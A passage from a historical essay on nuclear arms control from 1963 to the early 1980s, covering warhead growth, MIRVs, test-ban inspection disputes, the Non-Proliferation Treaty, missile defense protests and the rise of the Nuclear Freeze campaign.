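The number of American strategic warheads, by contrast, rose from an estimated 7,006 in 1959 to 13,960 in 1984. These estimates come from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, which lists strategic warheads separately and was published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has long tracked nuclear arsenals. The table's figures are not fully comparable with the official ones, since its total for 1959 is about a quarter higher than the government's, but that difference is much too small to explain a doubling. The United States was getting rid of many short-range and obsolete weapons while adding warheads that could reach the Soviet Union.

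The United States also replaced many warheads, which the totals don't show. From 1964 to 1970 it built at least 12,573 and retired 15,651, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Some of the retired weapons were only returned for conversion, and the count of new ones leaves out types still in service when the government released it. Even so, the figures fit a complaint Boyer quotes from a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that governments had signed treaty after treaty without dismantling any weapons system except to replace it with a more modern one.

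### Missiles with several warheads

The most important American improvement of the period was the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or MIRV, which allowed one missile to attack several targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small powered platform carries the warheads through space and changes course before releasing each one, so that each falls toward a different place.

The United States first deployed missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in 1970. It had 1,054 land-based long-range missiles at the time and kept that number for years. By the mid-1970s, 550 of them were Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and the other 504 had one each, for a total of 2,154 warheads. The increase at sea was larger. The Navy put 496 Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, on 31 submarines. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of missile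 launchers, did not limit the number of warheads the missiles carried.

These warheads were much smaller than the bombs of the 1950s, which helps explain how the total yield could fall while the force became more capable. Accuracy mattered more than yield for destroying a missile in a hardened underground silo. Analysts often used a simple measure of a warhead's ability to do this:

K = Y^(2/3) / d²

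Y is the explosive yield and d is the typical distance by which the warhead misses. Halving the miss distance makes K four times as large, while achieving the same increase with a bigger explosion would take eight times the yield. A small, accurate warhead could therefore threaten a silo that a much larger but less accurate one would probably leave intact.

Putting several warheads on each missile gave both governments more reason to fire first in a crisis, and more reason to fear that the other would. Suppose each country has 300 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, destroying all 300 silos would take 600 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. With three warheads per missile, it would take 200, and the attacker would still have 100 left.

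Neither country could count on such a result. Some missiles would fail, the defender might launch its own before the attack arrived, and submarines at sea would survive. Still, a weapon that increased the reward for striking first added to the danger, even though the arsenal's total yield was falling. The treaty did not prevent this, because the laboratories could test the small new warheads underground.

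### How likely war was

The danger of nuclear war depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do. If the possible harm doubles, the likelihood must fall by more than half for the danger to fall.

The possible harm to people in the Soviet Union probably changed less after 1963 than the number of warheads did, because the United States could already have destroyed most Soviet cities. McNamara's analysts estimated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of its industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise the deaths to about 39 percent and add almost nothing to the industrial damage. The possible harm to Americans changed much more. In 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and by 1970 it had more than a thousand. Much of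 the United States might have survived a war in 1962, but a war ten years later could have destroyed it as a functioning country.

There are good reasons to think that war became less likely. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they behaved more cautiously afterwards. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, which came into service at the end of August. During the crisis, diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had announced his final decision to withdraw the missiles on Moscow radio to save time. The hotline agreement was separate from the test ban, so the test ban can be credited with it only to the extent that both were part of the same improvement in relations.

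Serious crises and accidents still occurred after 1963. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbors in June 1967, the Soviet and American leaders used the hotline to explain what their forces were doing. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. During another Middle Eastern war, in October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium.

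None of these crises seems to have been as dangerous as the one over Cuba in 1962, when American and Soviet forces confronted each other directly, with nuclear weapons nearby and poor communications. In the later crises, the leaders understood each other's intentions better and had more time. In 1968 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its clock forward again, but only to seven minutes to midnight, not back to two, so even its fairly pessimistic editors thought some of the improvement had lasted.

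The absence of a nuclear war does not prove that the danger was small. If the chance of war was 1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for the 15 years from 1964 to 1978 was 86 percent (0.99^15). Even with a yearly chance as high as 3 percent, it was 63 percent. We therefore have to judge whether the risk fell by how the governments behaved. On that evidence it probably did, though nobody can say by how much.

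It is also unclear whether the fall in the likelihood of war was large enough to make up for the greater harm a war would have done. It may well have been for the Soviet population, but the possible harm to Americans grew so much that a confident answer either way seems unjustified.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

When Kennedy signed the treaty, four countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By the end of the 1970s China and India had also tested them, and most experts believed that Israel had weapons too. The danger had grown in this respect, but there were far fewer nuclear states than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy had feared.

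The treaty deserves only a little of the credit. Kennedy hoped to hold back China's nuclear program but failed, although American officials considered joint military action against it with the Soviet Union. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev did not respond to American hints about such action. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence had predicted in October 1962 that China would continue its program regardless of what the Soviet Union did. China exploded its first nuclear device on October 16, 1964, just over 14 months after the treaty was signed.

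The treaty was also a weak barrier for countries that joined it. India joined in 1963 and tested a nuclear device underground in 1974 without breaking the treaty's terms. Underground testing cost more than atmospheric testing, which may have deterred a few governments. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the ban would stop the spread of weapons but thought it "worth a try." The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, American and Soviet pressure on allies, and many governments' lack of interest in building a bomb probably did more to limit the spread.

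### "An arms-control disaster"

In 1975 Bernard Feld, an arms control specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster." The first half of this verdict is well supported. The treaty made a temporary pause in atmospheric testing permanent for the countries responsible for most of the fallout, which probably prevented thousands of fatal cancers. The lulling claim is therefore wrong if it means that the treaty reduced no danger.

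Feld's word "disaster" is harder to defend. His frustration is understandable, since he was writing after twelve years of underground testing and five years of missiles with multiple warheads. But most of the growth in the American stockpile came before the treaty, and the Soviet leaders had strong reasons to catch up whether or not they could test in the atmosphere. If the negotiations had failed, both countries could have developed the same weapons using atmospheric tests as well as underground ones. The Joint Chiefs had wanted that freedom. The treaty also prevented some military research, such as testing how high-altitude nuclear explosions would affect missiles and radar.

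The treaty looks much worse when compared with a comprehensive test ban, which would have made it difficult to develop reliable new warheads for the missiles of the 1970s. Burr and Montford see the limited agreement as a sign of the "deeper failure" to reach a comprehensive one, and "failure" seems a better word than Feld's "disaster". The treaty would have been a disaster only if it had kept the governments from reaching a stronger agreement.

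## What continued pressure might have won

The last premise of the lulling claim is that continued pressure would have won more. No record can settle this, because the pressure didn't continue, but the premise is plausible only if a stronger agreement was within reach and campaigners could have influenced the people blocking it. The obvious candidate is a comprehensive test ban. The governments had spent almost five years negotiating one, and by early 1963 they seemed to be only a few inspections apart.

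### Three inspections or seven

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. In the early 1960s, scientists could often tell the two apart from seismograph records, but smaller explosions were harder to distinguish. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 thought their monitoring network could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the site in doubtful cases.

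Within months, American officials decided that the experts had been too optimistic. Burr and Montford write that this was largely a mistake, because the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly disputed the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the error. Meanwhile, Eisenhower's science adviser told him that catching a series of tests below five kilotons would require inspecting about 1,715 events a year. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a government could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, so that 100 kilotons might look like half a kiloton. Hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take a hole of about a million cubic meters. A panel that reviewed the idea doubted that it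 was practical but could not fault the theory.

The two sides' positions on yearly inspections in the Soviet Union moved as follows:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | no number proposed | none |

The gap was even smaller in private. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five, and the Soviet side was not interested in any number above three. Harold Macmillan's chief scientific adviser, however, remembered seven as the lowest number Kennedy could accept when he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989. Khrushchev believed that an American diplomat had hinted at two to four. The diplomat denied it, and his interpreter backed him up.

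A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. The original demand for 20 inspections came from a rule that inspectors should visit a fifth of all unexplained events, which implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose a government secretly held ten tests and the inspectors chose sites at random. With q inspections, the chance that they would visit at least one of the ten was about

1 − (1 − q/100)^10

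This gives a 26 percent chance with three inspections, 52 percent with seven and 89 percent with twenty. If there were only 50 unexplained events a year, the chances with three and seven inspections rise to 46 and 78 percent. Intelligence reports would have helped the inspectors choose where to look, but the inspectors might also have reached the right place and found nothing.

Seven inspections were therefore better than three, but there was no threshold above which a treaty became safe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Macmillan's adviser called them arbitrary. Macmillan thought a few undetected explosions were a risk worth taking, because developing a new warhead required a series of tests, which would arouse suspicion. Waldegrave, giving a British view 25 years later in *The Partial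 Test-Ban Treaty*, writes that for Macmillan's government the 1963 treaty represented "the failure of larger hopes."

Khrushchev objected to inspection itself, not just to the number of inspections. He regarded it as spying, with some reason, since Eisenhower had hoped that a treaty would put "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. When the Western negotiators raised the comprehensive ban in Moscow in July 1963, he withdrew even his offer of three inspections. A determined public campaign for splitting the difference might have worked if the number had been the only obstacle. Burr and Montford doubt that agreeing on a number would have been enough, because the two sides still had to settle how the inspections would work.

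### The two-thirds rule

A treaty also needed the votes of two thirds of the senators present. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called this a "minority veto," which hard-liners could use to block Kennedy unless he met their terms. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty by 80 to 19, so it would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted no. A comprehensive ban would almost certainly have lost more than 15 of those votes. In April 1963 conservatives in both parties were attacking Kennedy's verification proposals as too weak. The Joint Chiefs thought a ban that covered even the smallest underground tests would invite cheating. By June, Kennedy's advisers were reluctant to publish their latest draft of a comprehensive treaty because they feared a "head-on collision" over it in Congress.

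By the end of May 1963, some senators who wanted a test ban had already lowered their goal to a partial treaty. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 of them proposed a resolution urging one, and they wanted the United States to stop atmospheric and underwater tests even if the Soviet Union refused. The movement was still strong and fallout was near its peak when they proposed this, so it is hard to argue that a little more pressure that summer would have produced a comprehensive ban.

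The prospects were somewhat better over the next few years. A Pentagon research program had found that earthquakes were less of a problem than officials had feared, and that new instruments could help identify underground tests. Outsiders could also do some of the monitoring. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, Alva Myrdal (1982) describes a Swedish station at Hagfors that recorded even very small underground tests and published the results. Myrdal, who directed Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, had persuaded her government to pay for it. The movement had already taught parents about strontium-90, and it might have taught them enough seismology to question the demand for inspectors.

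Continued campaigning would also have put pressure on the right government. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a defense research group, points out that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. That usually limits what a campaign can win from two rival powers. But in late 1961 the Soviet Union had said that each country should monitor a ban with its own instruments, while the United States insisted on inspectors. If Soviet leaders had kept to that position, the remaining obstacle would have been in Washington, where campaigners had some influence.

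However, Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, the same week that China exploded its first nuclear device. His successors were building up their missile forces and may not have wanted to stop testing. Even before then, American officials had worried about being bound by a test ban while China carried on. A comprehensive ban after 1964 would have required both superpowers to stop testing while China and France continued.

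The 1970 essay suggests that the West missed a different opportunity. In July 1963 Khrushchev also proposed freezing or cutting military budgets, reducing the forces in Germany, and posting inspectors at airfields and railway junctions to prevent surprise attacks. According to the essay, Kennedy could at least have obtained a promise of wider arms talks, and negotiations on long-range missiles could have begun then instead of in 1969. Wider talks seem a more realistic goal for a strong movement than a comprehensive ban, since starting them needs no Senate vote. But when Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers in 1964, it led to no agreement. The Soviet Union was far behind at the time and had little reason to accept.

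### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments kept reaching agreements after the movement faded. The first important one was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. By 1975, 99 countries had signed.

The superpowers had their own reasons for wanting this treaty, and neither needed demonstrators to see the advantage of limiting the number of nuclear powers. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a set of case studies of American and Soviet cooperation, connects the treaty to bargaining between 1964 and 1966 over whether the United States would share control of nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting them.

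Myrdal saw the weakness of the arrangement before the treaty was finished. Myrdal (1967), in *New Roads to Disarmament*, a paper she presented in Warsaw, Belgrade and Zagreb, listed four measures on the agenda in Geneva:

- a non-proliferation treaty
- a complete test ban
- an end to producing nuclear material for weapons
- limits on missiles and missile defenses

The last three would have required the nuclear powers to give something up. The superpowers actively promoted only the first. This baffled Myrdal, because a test ban or an end to producing the material would have restrained the countries without weapons just as well, and many of them would have been more willing to sign. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* treats the division between nuclear "haves" and "have nots" as a core feature of the 1968 treaty.

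At this point the United States was asking other countries to give up nuclear weapons while it tested several dozen a year. A strong movement could have demanded an end to those tests, but by then most American peace activists were working against the war in Vietnam.

### The fight over missile defense

Public pressure did return briefly over missile defense. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a system called Sentinel, which would use nuclear-armed missiles to destroy incoming ones. The Army planned to put some sites near large cities, and when it began choosing land in 1968, residents around Boston, Chicago and Seattle objected to having nuclear weapons in their suburbs. Scientists who opposed the system for other reasons helped them make their case.

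In March 1969 President Nixon moved the project away from the cities. Renamed Safeguard, it would mainly protect missile silos, starting in thinly populated parts of North Dakota and Montana. This resembled what the governments had done about fallout in 1963, in that Nixon removed the danger people could see from their homes but kept the weapon.

This time the opposition did not collapse at once. Campaigners held rallies into the summer, and many senators now doubted that the system would work or was worth the money. In August an amendment to stop it received 50 votes, one short of a majority. Boyer argues that the debate was mostly confined to strategists, columnists and arms control specialists. He seems right about the technical arguments, but his evidence for public indifference is the remark Jerome Wiesner made in 1967, more than a year before the suburban protests.

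In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two missile defense sites, and the other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Meyer counts the treaty as a win for the campaign, though not one that peace activists could easily boast about, because it left both countries' offensive missiles able to get through.

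Specialists and some senators also opposed multiple warheads, but these went into existing silos and onto submarines. They needed no new sites near suburbs, and no comparable local protest developed. The SALT I agreements strictly limited antimissile systems, which had provoked the local protests, but did not limit multiple warheads. This is some of the best evidence that continued pressure could have mattered after 1963.

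This is still only one comparison, and the governments had good reasons to treat the two systems differently anyway. Missile defense was expensive and might not have worked, while multiple warheads were cheap and effective. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the missile defense treaty to pursue disarmament, a more stable balance and an advantage for the United States. If so, officials might have wanted the treaty even without protests. The protests probably mattered most by making Safeguard so unpopular in the Senate that Nixon could not count on money for a larger system.

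The campaign against missile defense also had an easier task than the one for a comprehensive ban. A simple majority of the Senate can stop a weapon by refusing to fund it, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote.

### Later attempts to end testing

The threshold treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In February 1960, when campaigners were at their most active, the United States had proposed a much stricter limit of about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the idea on condition that both sides also stopped smaller tests while their scientists studied how to detect them, and Eisenhower agreed to halt those tests temporarily. In 1974, without a movement to satisfy, the governments settled on a limit close to one that Harold Brown, soon to be director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, had suggested in December 1959. The Senate had still not approved even this weaker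 treaty in 1989.

The next attempt came closer to testing the fourth premise. In 1977 President Carter began negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain for a comprehensive ban. He wanted the treaty, but little organized public pressure supported him. According to Macmillan's former adviser, the weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban, partly on the grounds that they had to test old warheads for reliability, an argument he considered spurious. He also describes how representatives of the Joint Chiefs sat on the American negotiating team and how a senior British defense scientist worked with like-minded Americans to obstruct the talks. Progress stopped in 1979, and President Reagan let the negotiations lapse after he took office in 1981.

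The adviser strongly supported a test ban and heavily blamed his opponents in the bureaucracy. He said less about worsening relations with the Soviet Union, which invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Even so, his account shows how a president could want a ban and fail to get his own government to negotiate one. Letters, rallies and friendly senators might have made it politically harder for officials to obstruct him.

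Campaigning against underground tests revived in the 1980s, with large protests at the Nevada test site. Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, credits disarmament groups with pressing Congress to pass a law in 1992 that halted American testing for nine months, restricted later tests and required testing to end by late 1996. Unlike a treaty, the law did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When President Clinton hesitated over a permanent ban in 1993, the groups campaigned again, and he extended the halt. But the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, which had weakened the case for new warheads.

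Governments signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the treaty is still not in force because the United States and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. The table lists what these agreements restricted.

| Agreement | Main restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons for more countries | The existing nuclear powers' arsenals |
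| SALT I, 1972 | Missile defense sites and missile launchers | The number of warheads on each missile |
| Threshold treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Existing weapons; the treaty is not in force |

Governments probably did not need a mass movement to make them negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this list does not prove that they never needed one. The agreements of 1968 and 1974 required the superpowers to give up very little, and the strictest part of SALT I dealt with the one weapon that had recently provoked public protest. It seems that governments did not need outside pressure to reach agreements they already wanted, and that pressure was most useful when an agreement would stop a weapons program that powerful officials wanted to continue.

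### Myrdal and Wittner

Myrdal drew a harsher conclusion. Meyer cites her 1976 book, *The Game of Disarmament*, for her charge that arms control protected the arms race. According to the Kirkus review, she held both superpowers responsible for the danger of nuclear war but accused the United States of sabotaging several major opportunities for disarmament. She had first-hand knowledge of the negotiations, and the record after 1963 gives her conclusion a good deal of support.

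She had judged the 1963 treaty less severely in her 1967 paper, where she called it "our greatest disarmament success so far," though she thought the governments had chosen a test ban mainly because preparations for it were furthest along. She grew more disappointed as the next steps failed to follow. This suggests that she objected less to taking a first step than to governments stopping there.

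Wittner takes almost the opposite view. He compares telling the history of nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement to telling the history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. His best evidence comes from officials. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in November 1961 record Kennedy's doubts that the country could ever test in Nevada again "for domestic political reasons." McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that world opinion was the main cause of the 1963 treaty. Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave most of the credit to SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Kennedy's doubts are especially useful evidence because he expressed them privately at the time. But they concerned atmospheric tests in Nevada, and the United States was already testing underground there.

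Other specialists accept part of Wittner's argument. When he gave a talk at the Wilson Center, reported in its *Confronting the Bomb*, the historian David Patterson replied that the movement was only one of several important influences on fairly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a former arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement daily, but that officials also had wide freedom to act and worked to change public opinion themselves. According to the 1970 essay, public opinion would probably not have produced even the 1963 treaty without the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to reduce military spending.

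Some of Wittner's evidence also weakens the case that a continuing test ban campaign was essential. Bundy recalled that no president could have expected Americans' support if he had used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and Nixon complained that using them would have caused an uproar at home and abroad. These fears restrained officials in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when few people were campaigning against nuclear weapons. Widespread beliefs about the bomb and a large antiwar movement were apparently enough to make using it seem politically impossible, but they did not stop the development of new warheads, which most people never heard about.

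Myrdal and Wittner both thought that governments left to themselves would keep building weapons, and that public pressure was the remedy. In her Nobel lecture, Myrdal placed her hopes in the new protest movement and predicted that leaders would sooner or later have to give way to "common sense and the will of the people."

Timing is the hardest problem for the fourth premise, because the war in Vietnam would probably have absorbed the American movement anyway. Campaigners would have had to win a comprehensive ban before 1965, despite a change of leaders in Moscow, the first Chinese test and a Senate where a third of the members could block it. That seems unlikely. If part of the movement had kept working on nuclear issues during the war, it might have won smaller things, such as a tighter limit on underground tests or restrictions on multiple warheads before the United States deployed them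 in 1970. The missile defense fight makes such gains plausible but does not show that they would have happened.

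## The return of protest in the late 1970s and its second decline

Large protests against nuclear weapons did not return until the early 1980s, although the Vietnam War ended in 1975. This suggests that the war was not the only thing keeping Americans from campaigning. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, his history of the movement since 1971, Wittner calls the arms race and the movement "largely forgotten" until about 1976 and dates the first signs of revival to 1975-78.

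Randall Forsberg, the researcher who proposed the Nuclear Freeze, thought the end of the war at first made protest harder. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), she said that Americans were tired of criticizing themselves, and that the national mood from about 1974 to 1979 left little room for criticism of the military. She cited no polls, but her account would explain why protest was slow to return.

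### What ended the quiet

Part of the revival began with nuclear power. Local groups were already opposing power plants when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The next year the Indian Point plant, north of New York City, had a leak. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*, environmentalists and peace activists learned from these accidents that they could work together. Radiation could again reach people's homes in peacetime, as fallout had.

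The failure of SALT II encouraged protest in a different way, by showing people who had left the problem to negotiators that negotiation was failing. President Carter signed the treaty, which would have limited long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. It met strong opposition in the Senate, and Carter withdrew it in January 1980 after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Forsberg considered the treaty weak because it set ceilings on the next generation of weapons without canceling any of them. She found it absurd that such a weak treaty had run into so much trouble, and decided it was time for a public movement to demand arms control. Meyer includes the failure of SALT II among the events that can set off mass protest, which fits his theory that movements grow when institutions no longer seem able to manage a danger.

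New missiles revived the sense of danger in Europe. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, in late 1977. In December 1979 NATO decided to put American cruise and Pershing II missiles in five Western European countries while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' weapons. People knew where the missiles would go. Britain was to receive 96 of them at the Greenham Common air base, where women set up a protest camp that lasted 19 years. CND grew from 9,000 members in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985, according to *Calling to Halt* (Macmillan), Bradford Martin's history of the Freeze.

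Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, made people more afraid of nuclear war and less confident that the government was dealing with the danger. He told reporters that the superpowers might exchange battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe without starting an all-out war. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, suggested that NATO might fire a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, and another official said that people could survive a nuclear war if they had enough shovels to dig shelters. The administration was also slow to begin arms talks. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70 percent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility (Cortright 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*).

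Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a paper based on files in Reagan's presidential library, attributes the campaign's sudden growth mainly to Reagan's policies. Forsberg insisted the campaign would have grown even if Carter had been re-elected. She was right about its origins, since the first local votes took place on the day of Reagan's election. But the huge crowds came only after he had been president for a year, and they might well have been much smaller under Carter.

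The economy may have helped too. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011) points out that Reagan planned to raise defense spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programs. Unemployment rose from 7.2 percent in December 1980 to 10.8 percent two years later. The recession can't explain the first votes, but it gave people who cared more about jobs than missiles a reason to oppose the arms buildup.

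The United States had added thousands of warheads to its missiles during the quiet years with little protest, so new weapons alone had not been enough to bring people back. *Peace Protest and Policy* (Meyer, 1993) calls it a "riddle" that public mobilization fluctuated so much while American nuclear policy stayed fairly stable over four decades. By 1981, for the first time since the early 1960s, Americans had both a danger they could picture and good reason to doubt that officials were controlling it.

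### Forsberg's proposal

Forsberg came to arms control by accident in 1968, when she was living in Sweden and took a temporary job as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. According to *Calling to Halt*, she read there about the 1963 deadlock over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and wondered why the two sides had not compromised on five. She later studied arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded a small research institute.

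In December 1979 Randall Forsberg gave a ten-minute speech to about 600 activists at a national conference of Mobilization for Survival, a coalition opposed to both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. The peace movement was then at a low point, and its demands ranged from stopping a single weapon to total disarmament. She urged the groups to unite behind one demand of moderate size, because she thought small demands did not inspire people and utopian ones seemed hopeless. Some of the groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. She told them to ask the same of the Soviet Union, because one-sided proposals put most Americans off. She also advised them to pair every warning about nuclear war with this practical first step, since warnings alone left people in despair.

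Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Forsberg argued that the next generation of weapons, built to destroy the other side's missiles, would make war more likely in a crisis. She thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so both countries could stop where they were and negotiate reductions later.

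The Freeze was as easy to explain as "stop testing" had been, but much harder for governments to satisfy with a partial measure, because moving tests underground would have done nothing about production or deployment. Forsberg knew this history well and complained that the 1963 treaty had let governments go on developing new bombs where the fallout "didn't get into our milk." The history very likely influenced the wording of her proposal, though she did not say so.

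The organizers took care to look respectable. They put their headquarters in St. Louis, where volunteers had once collected baby teeth, because it was in the middle of the country. Harold Willens, a businessman who financed much of the California campaign, had a passage about moving money from weapons to social programs deleted from the state's ballot measure after polls suggested it might lose almost 10 percent of the vote. He also advised the national coordinator, Randy Kehler, to "scrap the 1960s retreads." Kehler was himself a 1960s activist who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft.

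### What had survived

Veterans like Kehler were a large part of what remained from earlier campaigns. Three older peace groups published the *Call* with Forsberg's institute. Two of them, the American Friends Service Committee and the Fellowship of Reconciliation, were religious pacifist organizations founded long before the atomic bomb, and the third, Clergy and Laity Concerned, had formed to oppose the Vietnam War. They asked 40 or 50 national groups to reprint the *Call* in their newsletters or send it to their local chapters. Forsberg recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview that they had distributed several hundred thousand copies by the end of 1980.

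Many early supporters had also taken part in the arguments of the 1960s and 1970s. Linus Pauling endorsed the *Call*, and so did Jerome Wiesner and Bernard Feld, who had described the 1963 treaty as "an arms-control disaster." The pediatrician Helen Caldicott revived Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group from the test ban years. The Federation of American Scientists also recovered, as Wittner (2009) notes in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear*.

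SANE had lost much of its membership and influence after the quarrel over Vietnam in 1967. In the 1970s, according to its successor, Peace Action, it worked for SALT II and for laws to help military industries convert to civilian production. When Reagan announced in August 1981 that the United States would build neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, SANE began circulating a protest letter within days and gathered signatures from more than 24 organizations, which would have been much harder for a new group.

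The surviving networks probably sped up the revival. After the Bravo test of 1954, campaigners took more than three years to create SANE and six to fill Madison Square Garden. The Freeze went from Forsberg's speech to a rally of at least 750,000 people in two and a half years. Greater alarm in the early 1980s and familiarity with mass protest from the 1960s must explain part of this difference. But existing groups also helped, as in California, where Jo and Nick Seidita read about the Massachusetts votes in a magazine and started organizing through their Unitarian church network in December 1980. By the following August, 84 groups had joined them.

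However, these organizations could not restart a mass movement by themselves. Most had existed throughout the early 1970s but reached few people then. They kept experienced staff, mailing lists and meeting places ready until the public became interested again.

### The size of the Freeze

Kehler and other activists in western Massachusetts put the Freeze on the ballot in November 1980, earlier than the national organizers wanted. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, as Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Reagan carried 33 of the 62 towns on the same day, and 30 of those also backed the Freeze. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings endorsed it.

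On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to New York's Central Park in what was then the largest political rally in American history. That fall the Freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. About 18 million people voted on it nationwide, and 60 percent said yes. In California, where administration officials had gone to speak against it, it passed by only 52 to 48 percent.

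Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent for a freeze, almost the same as in 1982, but some movement leaders described public support as "a mile wide and an inch deep." In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60 percent favored a freeze, but 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. A *New York Times*/CBS poll found 72 percent in favor, but the proportions roughly reversed when respondents were asked about a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage.

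Far fewer people did regular work for the campaign. Forsberg said the number of local peace groups grew from a few hundred to 5,000, with ten or twenty members each. That makes 50,000 to 100,000 active members, or at most about one American in 2,300. She also said half a million people were still preparing for the next wave in the late 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with her other figures.

The Freeze did less well in Congress. The organizers had wanted to spend several years building local support before going to Washington, but Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey introduced freeze resolutions in early 1982. This brought the campaign its first heavy national news coverage. In August the House of Representatives rejected a resolution by 204 votes to 202. The fall elections brought in more supporters, and in May 1983 the House passed a new version by 278 to 149. It was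 not binding, covered only weapons whose limits both countries could verify, and allowed the freeze to lapse if reductions did not follow. Within a few weeks the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and in the fall the Senate rejected the freeze.

### Decline before a treaty

Forsberg thought the most active period of the Freeze ended in late 1984, while Peterson believes the movement had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign that year. The superpowers did not sign a treaty on medium-range missiles until December 1987, so the decline is a second test of how an official response can affect a movement, this time without an agreement.

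| Date | What officials did | What the movement did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scraps its own | Activists are at work in 43 states |
| April–May 1982 | Reagan says a nuclear war "cannot be won" and announces talks on long-range weapons | Activists prepare the New York rally |
| June–November 1982 | The White House campaigns against the Freeze | The rally takes place, and nine of ten states vote yes |
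| March 1983 | Reagan proposes a missile defense | Supporters lobby the House |
| November 1983 | The first new missiles reach Europe, and the Soviet Union leaves the talks on them | About 100 million people watch *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war |
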